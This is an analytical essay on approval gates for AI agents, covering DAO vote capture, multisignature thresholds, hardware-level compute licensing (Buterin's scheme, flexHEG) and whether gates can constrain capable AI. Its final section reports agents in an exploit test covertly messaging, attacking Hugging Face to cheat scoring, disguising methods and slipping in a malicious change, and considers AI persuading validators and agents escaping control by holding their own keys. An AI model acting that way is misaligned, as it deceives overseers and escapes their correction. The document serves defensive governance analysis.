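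A panel of named signers has no tokens for sale, but an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive its members. Under a k-of-n rule, the attacker needs k signers to approve a bad action and n − k + 1 to block a good one. With five signers and a threshold of three, three signers can do either. If all five must approve, the attacker needs all five to pass a bad action but only one to block a good one. Arbitrum's Security Council needs nine of its 12 members to act, so four can prevent an emergency repair.

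When an approval requires k signatures, how hard it is to corrupt depends on the k signers who are easiest to corrupt. Adding a signer without raising the threshold can therefore weaken a panel, especially if the new signer is careless or short of money. Signers who depend on the same employer may all give in to the same threat. At Bybit, the attackers controlled what the signers saw, so they did not need to corrupt anyone.

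Controlling which proposals reach a vote can be as useful as controlling the votes. In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only approved insiders could put forward a proposal. Under such a rule, insiders who profited from a misbehaving purchasing agent could prevent a vote on switching it off by never proposing one. The order of the options may matter too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* reports that an option's position on the ballot was associated with how much voting power it received.

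A proposal can also have hidden effects. Bennett and colleagues recount a May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The attacker copied an earlier proposal, added a hidden routine, and then used the routine to take money from the treasury.

The holder of an upgrade key can override the votes by replacing the contract that counts them, for example to change a three-of-five rule to one-of-five. The key therefore needs at least as much protection as the most valuable decision the gate controls. A similar weakness exists wherever people have to carry out the result. Half of the 48 DAOs vote on a separate platform, and nearly all of those rely on a small group of signers to put the decision into effect, so anyone who captures that group can ignore the vote.

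### When AI agents hold the votes

AI agents could make capture harder by raising turnout. Balietti and colleagues suggest that an agent could watch for relevant proposals and vote according to its owner's preferences, even on a Sunday night or during the summer holidays. If agents raised the votes against the $250,000 payment from 80,000 to 400,000, the supplier's owner would need five times as many tokens to outvote them.

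But many of those votes might depend on the same AI model, so one faulty or malicious update could change them all. Xia and colleagues warn that a single capable agent could collect delegated votes from many users. They cite experiments in which people delegated their votes two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the results were worse than when everyone voted directly.

The agent requesting approval might also vote on the request. The purchasing agent handles money, so it could easily buy or rent tokens. It could also run thousands of wallets and vote consistently with all of them. A rule against voting on one's own requests is easy to apply to five named signers, but hard to apply on an open ledger, where nobody can reliably tell which wallets belong to the agent.

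In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia and colleagues propose that AI agents should never hold more than a fixed share, τ, of the total voting power:

AI voting power ≤ τ × total voting power

They found no DAO that enforces such a cap. Its effect would depend heavily on how the total is defined. If τ is 20% and the total is the million votes in existence, AI agents could hold 200,000 votes, more than enough to defeat the 80,000 votes that people cast against the payment. If the total is instead the votes cast on each proposal, and people cast 80,000, AI agents could add at most 20,000.

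Either version requires the DAO to know which votes come from AI. A signature identifies only a key, so an agent could spread its tokens over wallets that appear to belong to people, or pay people to vote for it. Xia and colleagues conclude that a cap first needs a reliable way to give each voter a single identity, which no current standard guarantees. Even with such identities, the DAO would miss people who vote however their chatbot advises.

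### Defences and what they cost

Proof of personhood is the most direct defence against false identities. It gives each person one credential, for example after a biometric scan or a check of their social connections. Bennett and colleagues point out that this sacrifices some privacy and excludes people who cannot or will not enrol. People can also sell their credentials. Suppose each verified member has one vote, 800 members oppose the $250,000 payment, and a credential costs $50 on the black market. The supplier's owner could buy the 801 votes needed for about $40,000. Proof of personhood is therefore most useful where buying enough credentials to win the vote would cost more than the decision is worth.

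A secret ballot makes it harder for a buyer to check that a seller has voted as promised. In the Arbitrum committee election, the candidate could not confirm whom the purchased votes had supported, but the buyer could still trust LobbyFi, which controlled the votes it sold. Secrecy also reduces accountability, because people who delegate their votes cannot check how their delegate used them. Some systems hide votes only until the poll closes, which keeps voters from following the crowd but lets a buyer check afterwards how the seller voted.

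A random jury is hard to bribe in advance, but the draw may still pick people the attacker controls. If the organisation draws 12 jurors from a large pool and the attacker controls 8% of it, the chance that the attacker controls at least seven jurors is about one in 86,000. If the attacker controls 40% of the pool, the chance is 16%, and it rises to 82% over ten attempts with a new jury each time. A jury system therefore needs to limit how often somebody can resubmit a rejected request. It also needs a draw that nobody can rig and a way to prevent the attacker from reaching the chosen jurors. Finding and briefing jurors takes time, and members who are not chosen may resent having no say.

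Lock-ups require voters to keep their tokens for months or years, so that an attacker loses money if the decision lowers the price. If the price in the example fell from $5 to $3 before the supplier's owner could sell, the votes would cost $160,000 instead of $40,000, which is still less than the $250,000 payment. Lock-ups also exclude honest members who may need their money, which can leave power with a few wealthy holders. In 15 of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, owners have to lock up their tokens to register as voters.

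Several DAOs have less burdensome protections against a last-minute rush like the one at Compound. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if it reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have stopped the Compound proposal. The extension delays the decision, and Lido's rule prevents honest supporters who arrive late from voting.

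A system can require a proposal to pass two separate chambers, for example one of token holders and one of verified people. An attacker who fills the second chamber with false identities must still pay for a majority in the first. However, anyone who wants to block a proposal needs to capture only the cheaper chamber. Two votes also take more of people's time, and the chambers may disagree for reasons unrelated to capture.

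Appointed bodies have the best record so far of stopping vote capture. Pahari and colleagues identified ten past incidents in which somebody acquired tokens to attack a DAO. Five of the attacks failed, each because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the five successful attacks hit a DAO whose vetoer did not act. The sample is small, but it suggests that an alert committee can make up for a weak vote. After the 2024 vote, Compound's members gave a committee the power to veto proposals.

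Such a committee somewhat reduces a DAO's legitimacy. At Venus, another lending service, a proposal to take control of the treasury had a majority of the votes when the vetoer cancelled it. The veto probably saved the money, but the same power could block a majority's reasonable decision. Members can elect the committee to make it more accountable, but then an attacker can try to buy seats, as blockful's test showed.

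### Compared with a company's managers

A company's managers can be easier to capture than a vote. A supplier's owner might need to bribe only the finance director, and nobody else would see it. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) argues that a successful bribe must reach many tokens when power is widely spread, but only a few large holders in a centralised DAO. Buying votes also leaves more evidence. Arbitrum's delegates twice noticed a vote purchase in time to respond, which would be much less likely with a private payment to a manager.

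At AI developers, the larger danger is that managers could approve a bad action without being bribed. If a company earns more by letting its agent act without delay, its managers already have an interest that differs from the public's. An independent bank, auditor and insurer are less likely to share that interest, and someone who wanted a bad action approved would have to corrupt several of them.

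Company managers are identifiable and have contracts and legal duties, while many token holders are anonymous. Someone can also buy voting tokens on an exchange and sell them a week later, which isn't possible with a management position. A single rich buyer can even take control of the vote. Halaburda describes how Justin Sun, an entrepreneur, used a large holding to take control of Steem, a social network built on a blockchain. Many users left and created a copy named Hive, but people affected by an AI system usually can't escape it that way.

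Power in many projects is even more concentrated than their voting rules suggest. Allen and colleagues describe many cryptocurrency projects as "decentralized in name only". A token vote with low turnout and one dominant delegate may be no harder to capture than a finance director.

The five validators in the purchasing example should be harder to capture than either. An attacker can't buy the bank's vote on an exchange, and the bank, the auditor and the insurer each have their own reputation to protect. But if the agent's developer can replace any of them, or holds the upgrade key to the contract, an attacker needs to capture only the developer.

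## Collective permission for computing hardware

An organisation's gate covers only its own agents, however well it protects its validators, and a competitor can run agents with no gate. But every AI system needs computing power, and the most capable ones need thousands of specialised chips. Some proposals therefore put the gate on the chips, so that a group would decide whether the chips may keep running instead of whether an agent may take a particular action.

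Voting on whether chips may run takes far fewer decisions than voting on each action. The purchasing agent makes 730,000 tool calls a year, while a weekly vote on its chips would take 52 decisions, and the same 52 could cover every other agent that runs on similar chips. The chip would enforce the vote, so an operator could not avoid the gate by leaving it out of the software. However, nobody would judge individual actions. The voters would never hear of the $250,000 payment, which would go through as long as the chips were on.

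*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a model for the collective governance of AI agents. In its hardware version, people issue a signed licence through a slow collective process, with an expiry date and a cap on computing. The chip then enforces the cap without contacting anyone. People must still decide whether an agent has done harm, because the hardware cannot.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

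In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin considers what regulation he would support if superintelligent AI might be only about five years away. His first choice is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. He would support regulating hardware only if convinced that liability rules were not enough.

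The aim would be to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, giving people time to prepare. If the cut fell evenly, a training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years with 10% of the computing power, and 25 years with 1%.

Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Each week, the chip would need signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, and the hardware would stop if any signature were missing. Buterin leaves out the details, but each body could sign a short message that names the week. The chip would check the signatures against three public keys stored inside it, then let the hardware run until the week ended.

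A permission that expires is more reliable than an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that owners control what information reaches their chips, so they could block a "stop" signal. Under Buterin's proposal, hardware needs a weekly message to keep running, so an owner who blocked the message would shut down their own hardware.

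The signatures would be device-independent, so the same three would work on every machine. If the bodies wanted to halt all AI except one country's military systems, they would have to give that military a valid set of signatures, which anyone who obtained a copy could also use. The military might keep its copy secret. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the hardware could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof (which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where every owner could use them.

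Permission would therefore be all-or-nothing. Buterin wants this because governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The ledger is needed only to make the signatures public, so a transparency log might work just as well.

### One refusal stops everything

Under a three-of-three rule, any one body can shut down all the hardware by not signing. Like unanimous approval of payments, the scheme would miss few dangers but cause many false alarms. Suppose each body independently fails to recognise a real danger 20% of the time, and in 1% of weeks a bad reason, such as a cyberattack or a quarrel between governments, keeps it from signing. The table compares three rules.

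| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance that a real danger goes unstopped | Chance of at least one needless shutdown a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 49% | 0.005% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 79% |

Even if each body failed to sign in only one week in a thousand, the three-of-three rule would cause a needless shutdown in about 14% of years. A two-of-three rule looks better for most purposes, but Buterin is concerned with dangers that could end human control of the future, and missing 10% of those would be terrible. A grace period for late signatures would prevent some accidental shutdowns, but it would equally delay the effect of a deliberate refusal, because the hardware can't distinguish a refusal from a late signature.

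If the bodies learn of a danger just after signing, their refusal to sign again takes almost a week to stop the hardware. That delay is acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but not for an AI that is already copying itself to other computers. Daily signatures would shorten the delay but give the bodies seven times as many chances to miss one. Buterin considers the inconvenience of going online every week an advantage, because it would discourage extending the scheme to consumer hardware.

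The bodies also could not single out one dangerous system. If one company's agent started breaking into banks, they could stop every industrial AI system in the world or none. If a shutdown cost $10 billion a week, it would not be worth stopping an agent expected to do $1 billion of damage, even if all three bodies agreed about the danger. The scheme is therefore useful only against dangers whose expected damage exceeds the cost of a global shutdown, and smaller ones need other gates.

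Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Rules on the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would allow more selective control, because the chip would carry rules about which computations it may run. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the idea and presented it in a talk, *flexHEG*.

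The design has six parts. A casing around the chip contains sensors for heat, force and electrical interference, and a noise generator masks signals that might leak out. If somebody tampers with the casing, a self-disabling mechanism makes the chip permanently useless. A secure processor inside blocks any code that breaks the current rules. The fifth part is a channel for receiving new rules. The sixth is a set of encrypted links between chips, which let a large cluster apply a rule to the computation as a whole.

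One rule might require safety tests for every training run above a certain size, and keep the resulting model encrypted until it passed. Another might limit the number of advanced agents in the world to 50,000, with tradeable permits like those for taxis. Such rules give much finer control than Buterin's weekly yes-or-no decision, but they still apply to computations, not their consequences. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches software for security flaws. The chip cannot detect whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Presumably it also could not distinguish a payment to a real supplier from one to a fraudster.

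Davidad wants the rules to be public, so that no authority has a secret way to shut down an owner's work. The authorities could update them about every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an emergency. A mechanism similar to a smart contract would accept new rules only from a quorum of signers, and there would also be "a quorum to change the quorum". One government could then start the system and share control with others later, without replacing any chips. An update could also irreversibly rule out certain kinds of future rules, such as restrictions on medical research.

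Dalrymple also co-authored Petrie and colleagues' paper, the first of three on flexHEG from April 2025, but the papers are more cautious than the talk. They present rules enforced on the chip as only one option. The main alternative is verification, where the chip produces trustworthy evidence of how its owner has used it but does not block anything. The papers also drop the original goal that authorities would never need to know who owns a chip or where it is, because early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations.

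Petrie and colleagues think irreversible limits on future rules are probably infeasible, at least at first. Somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to apply them, and the firmware (the chip's built-in software) that enforced the definitions could never be corrected. Even if this worked, the people who set the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

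### How a quorum would change the rules

The second paper, Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, applies k-of-n approval to updates to the chip's firmware. An update can also change k or the list of authorised signers.

That flexibility is risky because, if five states share control under a three-of-five rule, any three could sign an update that removes the other two, then impose whatever they liked on those two states' chips. Changing the list of signers should therefore take more signatures than an ordinary update. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range.

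The third paper, Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, predicts that major states would insist on a veto. In its basic design, every approver must sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after perhaps three months, so that chip owners cannot keep using old ones. If the approvers failed to agree on new rules in time, all the chips would lock, and any one approver could use that threat to extract concessions. The design therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

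The extension creates a loophole. All the approvers could sign a stricter set of rules while some of them secretly sign an extension of the old set for use in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that stricter rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which rules they are running, though a state could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. They also suggest keeping the signing keys in devices that number each signature, to prevent two conflicting ones. Buterin's proof of publication might also help, because a published extension would no longer be secret.

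The expiry date also limits how fast a new rule can take effect. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, about 13 times the longest delay under Buterin's scheme. Ten-minute updates would solve this, but governments can't negotiate that quickly. They would have to agree on emergency measures in advance and authorize somebody to trigger them, which brings back the problem of trusting a small committee.

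### Technical and political progress by late 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. The mechanism closest to Buterin's scheme would require several parties to sign before a training run can start. It received the lowest rating, "speculative". It had no prototype, and nobody had worked out how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signer does not respond. FlexHEG and hardware off-switches were rated one level higher, "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

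Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has secret keys fused into it at manufacture, runs only signed firmware and can prove how it is configured. Ansari also describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. This 99% reduction would match the upper end of Buterin's target. The design resembles a commercial Intel product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

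*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals. It criticises existing designs as all-or-nothing and proposes slowing chips by degrees. If that worked, Buterin's three bodies could respond to an early warning by slowing all AI by a fifth. They would probably be much more willing to do that than to stop it altogether.

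Politicians have so far focused on where chips are. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling of advanced chips to China. Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a House committee passed a version in March 2026, and that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections, which Rehman criticises because owners could hide the evidence before an inspector arrived.

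The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips. The industry's public doubts may therefore understate what is technically possible. Still, reporting a chip's location is much easier than making its operation depend on three foreign signatures, and even the easier step has taken more than a year and a half to get this far.

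### Existing chips and physical attacks

A gate built into new chips would not control the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would take one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading chips, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. If superintelligence arrives five years after Buterin's essay, as he assumes, that might well be too late.

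Retrofitting would be faster. Most data centres use network cards to connect their servers, and a modified card could monitor or block the data passing through it. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the cards were easy to integrate, but a separate component is easier for an attacker to disconnect. A firmware update could be quicker still, although the chip's manufacturer would have to cooperate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most frontier chips and TSMC makes them. This concentration makes a gate easier to introduce, but it gives those companies great influence over whether it happens.

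Owners would also have the chips in their own buildings, where they could attack them with laboratory equipment. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably break even the best secure casings available today. For disabling a chip during an attack, Petrie and Aarne list options that include a voltage surge, millions of tiny one-way switches in the chip's circuits, and a small charge of nanothermite that burns its surface. The casing also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat, which is difficult without leaving openings for an attacker.

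Ansari recommends the lower standard used for nuclear material, where tampering need not be impossible as long as inspectors can detect it. Seals and cameras could meet that standard much sooner. But detection deters only owners who fear the consequences of being caught. A state that had decided to break a pause openly could cut the seals and carry on, so a gate meant to stop such a state needs chips that disable themselves.

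### The power to switch chips off

Whoever can withhold the signatures can threaten everyone who depends on the chips. Ansari thinks many states would reject remote shutdown for this reason, and rates it as politically speculative. Capturing a signing body would also be worth far more than capturing a DAO's treasury.

All-or-nothing permission only partly prevents signers from abusing their power to refuse. A body that refused to sign under Buterin's scheme would shut down its allies' hardware along with its rivals', so it could not single out a country for punishment. It could still demand concessions from everyone, especially if its own members used little AI. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly defeats the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's.

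For licences that cover particular devices, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, which protects owners well against coercion. But this also makes a dangerous AI project harder to stop, because the government of the country where it is based could license it alone. This is the one-of-three rule in the table above, which missed 49% of real dangers. No threshold avoids this conflict, because the power to refuse a licence can be used to threaten owners as well as to stop dangerous systems.

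Aarne and Petrie also propose a "bill of rights", a basic set of computations that chips would always allow, such as anything on a small enough cluster, so that losing permission would do less damage. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in these permanent rules, and a computation that seems harmless today might be dangerous with better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie would also keep the enforcement hardware out of personal devices. They argue that governments will adopt such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and that those governments would impose some form of control anyway. That is plausible, but a government's existing controls stop at its borders, while a shared signature could shut down chips in other countries.

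Their strongest reply is to use the chips for verification only, which gives no one a switch. They also expect such an agreement to be more stable. In their model of two rival states, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as

W × (1 − p) × v < 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds while v is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%. The model somewhat understates the temptation to cheat, because it treats losing the race as being just as bad as a catastrophe.

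Locks on the chips could raise v, because a state that secretly broke its own locks would be racing rivals whose chips were still restricted. With verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected a breach. But verification cannot stop a dangerous system, so this version has no approval gate and relies on the threat of retaliation.

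## Whether a gate constrains a highly capable system

Most of the gates described so far had to cope with mistakes, fraud or vote buying. An AI system that is better than its validators at hacking, arguing or specialist work is a harder test, because it may find weaknesses that none of them knows about. Whether a gate would still constrain it depends on four conditions:

- Coverage: every harmful effect has to pass through the gate.
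- Understanding: the validators can tell what they are approving and what it will lead to.
- Independence: the system cannot steer the validators' judgement.
- Refusal: when the validators refuse an action, it does not happen.

If all four conditions held, the gate would constrain the system whatever its aims were. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 66% chance that all four held. A more capable system would also make each of them less likely to hold.

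### Routes nobody listed

Anderson's rule that a security check must be always invoked is useful only if somebody knows all the routes. In July 2026, OpenAI turned out to be wrong about the routes open to its own agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave each other messages in a system that supplied their software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

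The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in.

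No approval gate controlled these agents' access to Hugging Face, so the case doesn't show how validators or an enforcement point would have performed. METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of the actions. But anyone who had built a gate around the agents' known connections would have relied on the same mistaken belief about what the agents could reach.

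A gate needs much better coverage to stop a deliberate search for gaps than to stop accidents. Suppose there are 100 routes by which an agent could do harm, and each independently has a 1% chance of being unguarded. An agent that makes a mistake on a random route bypasses the gate 1% of the time. A system that tries every route has a 63% chance of finding at least one unguarded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If agents share what they learn, all of them can use a route that one of them finds.

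The usual reply is to list the permitted routes and close all others. Tomašev and colleagues want a market for agents to work this way, with every input and output defined, monitored and gated. They also describe a "leakage problem". Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. The purchasing agent could not run the organisation's servers if its only channel were a payment form, but the organisation could have a second agent with almost no other access prepare the large payments.

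Software cannot close every channel. Tomašev and colleagues point to research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Any text a person reads, including a request for approval, can also change what that person does.

### Harmless steps and expert work

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for three changes over a month. The first lets the ordering system give new suppliers accounts automatically. The second lets those accounts read delivery records, which are in the same folder as the organisation's bank passwords. The third makes logins last 90 days instead of one, because suppliers keep complaining. Each request has a sensible reason, but together they give any stranger who registers as a supplier three months to read the passwords.

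Validators who judge requests one by one would probably miss harm that arises only from a combination of requests, and they can't check every combination. At 40 consequential requests a day, 20 working days produce 800 requests, which form about 85 million sets of three. The requests in a harmful combination could also come from several agents, each making one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that knowledge of the individual agents may not be enough to predict a group's harmful behaviour.

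Asking for approval of the whole plan helps if the agent has a plan and discloses it. It therefore works well for an honest agent whose steps happen to be harmful in combination. But a deceptive agent could present its plan as three unrelated ones, and an agent that decides each step as it goes may have no plan to submit.

Limits on cumulative effects don't depend on disclosure. If the organisation capped the number of accounts that can read the password folder, regardless of who asks or why, the second request above would fail. But somebody has to identify in advance which quantity to cap. The cap also has to apply to all agents together, since ten agents with a limit of $50,000 each can spend $500,000.

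The validators may see the entire plan and still lack the expertise to judge it. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, based on 117 flaws from past audits. When an agent reported a flaw that the human auditors had not listed, OpenAI could not reliably tell whether it was real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that reviewed the test, found that nobody could exploit at least four of its "high severity" flaws in practice. If specialists can't agree on the flaws in old, published code, an insurer voting on new code from a more capable author is unlikely to judge it correctly.

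A machine-checkable proof reduces how much the validators have to understand. The code's author supplies a mathematical proof that the code has a stated property, and a small program checks every step. The validators need to understand the property and trust the checker, but they don't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. This would suit a property such as "this program never pays an account that is not on the approved list", but not one such as "this supplier is honest".

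Proving properties of the agent itself is mostly infeasible. Xia and colleagues note that current methods can verify a simple rule-based program against its specification, but not a language model with 13 billion parameters. A gate can avoid this problem by requiring proofs about the code that an agent submits, regardless of how the agent produced it.

### Validators who have heard the argument

A system that cannot bypass the validators might persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political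 topic.

The 56 elite debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
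| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making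 things up.

Online volunteers are a poor stand-in for validators. They had no duty to check anything and nothing to lose, whereas an auditor can demand documents and may be liable for a bad decision. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but the stakes were still low. The effects on attitudes also faded. Among people the researchers resurveyed five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't protect a gate, because a validator might vote the same afternoon they were persuaded, and the payment could not be recovered.

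Extra voters may add little protection if they all hear the same argument. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. If five validators who initially opposed a bad payment responded in the same way, each independently, a 3-of-5 rule would approve it 46% of the time after the AI's argument and 9–22% of the time after a person's. With 21 voters and a majority rule, the payment would still pass 43% of the time after the AI's argument. If that argument won over 55% of opponents, the payment would pass 59% of the time with five voters and 68% with 21.

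Real votes would probably be less independent than this. If all the validators read the same written case, they will all miss whatever it leaves out, which is a common-cause error. The system could also draft a thousand versions, test them on simulated voters and submit the one that worked best.

Limiting the length and speed of the agent's messages is an easy defence, but in the experiment it only brought the AI down to the level of a well-coached champion debater. Keeping the agent from talking to the validators at all would be safer. It could instead fill in a form with fixed fields, and the bank and the auditor could obtain their evidence elsewhere. Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, so paying somebody to argue against each large request might also help.

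AI validators don't obviously solve the problem. METR's team had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had tried to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first reviewer's account might even overstate the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

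The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. Letting copies of an agent's own model cast the votes on that agent's requests would be unwise.

### Flaws in the gate's own code

An agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. ExploitGym told agents that using any method that didn't exploit the specified flaw would count as a failure, and many responded by researching how to disguise the method they had used. If a smart contract enforces the refusal, the contract is an obvious place for an agent to look for a way to bypass it.

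In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this ability entirely in simulation, using 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Ten AI models between them broke 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Some models might have read about the older attacks during training, so the researchers also looked at contracts attacked after that training. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, broke 13 of 20.

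Every contract in that test had a known flaw, so the results don't mean that half of all contracts are breakable. Xiao and colleagues also had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, or about one for every 1,400 contracts. Each attempt with the cheaper model cost an average of $1.22. At that price, an attacker could afford about 200,000 attempts on a gate protecting $250,000, though repeated attempts would bring diminishing returns.

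Newer models are considerably better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploitation part of EVMbench in February 2026, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin's criticisms cast some doubt on the exact scores, but a few mislabelled flaws are unlikely to explain a doubling. Anthropic later reported that its Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of the test by Xiao and colleagues. OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts receive much more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to break.

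The agents in EVMbench were better at exploiting flaws than at finding all of them or repairing them. Agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after the first one. One flaw is enough for an attacker, but a defender has to find every serious one.

Machine-checked proofs are the best answer to this imbalance. They have traditionally taken a lot of expert work, such as the roughly 20 person-years spent verifying the seL4 operating system kernel. A contract that counts signatures is much easier to verify because it is so small. Its developers could prove that it never marks a payment as approved unless three different listed keys have signed that payment's hash. If the proof and its assumptions are sound, no attacker can break that property, however capable. Few other parts of a gate have this advantage, since most depend on people noticing what a cleverer system is doing.

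An attacker can still exploit a proof's assumptions. A proof about counting signatures doesn't protect the keys, the power to upgrade the contract or the server that connects to the bank. Xia and colleagues mention Moonwell, a cryptocurrency project that lost $1.78 million because somebody misconfigured an oracle. They also cite an analysis of two Ethereum account standards that together allow attacks neither allows alone. The organisation would therefore need proofs for the whole path from the vote to the payment.

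### Agents that hold their own keys

A ledger that enforces a refusal can also help the refused agent keep operating, because it checks only keys, and a program can control an account as easily as a person can. Xia and colleagues describe newer standards that would give agents registered identities, reputations and ways to pay one another. Only 2 of 13 AI-specific standards had become final, but Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents already had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024.

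An agent that holds its own keys and earns enough to pay for its own computing is "self-sovereign". Suppose the purchasing agent got $250,000 in cryptocurrency past the gate, into an account whose key only it held, and copied itself to a rented server. Deleting the original would not stop the copy. At $20 an hour, the money would pay for the server for 17 months. The five validators could not vote to take the money back, because moving it would now require the agent's key, just as it had previously required enough of their signatures.

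Carlson counts programs with "no central point of control or failure" among the safety benefits of distributed ledgers. This design would help protect a safety rule from an AI trying to delete it, but it would also make a dangerous program just as hard for people to delete.

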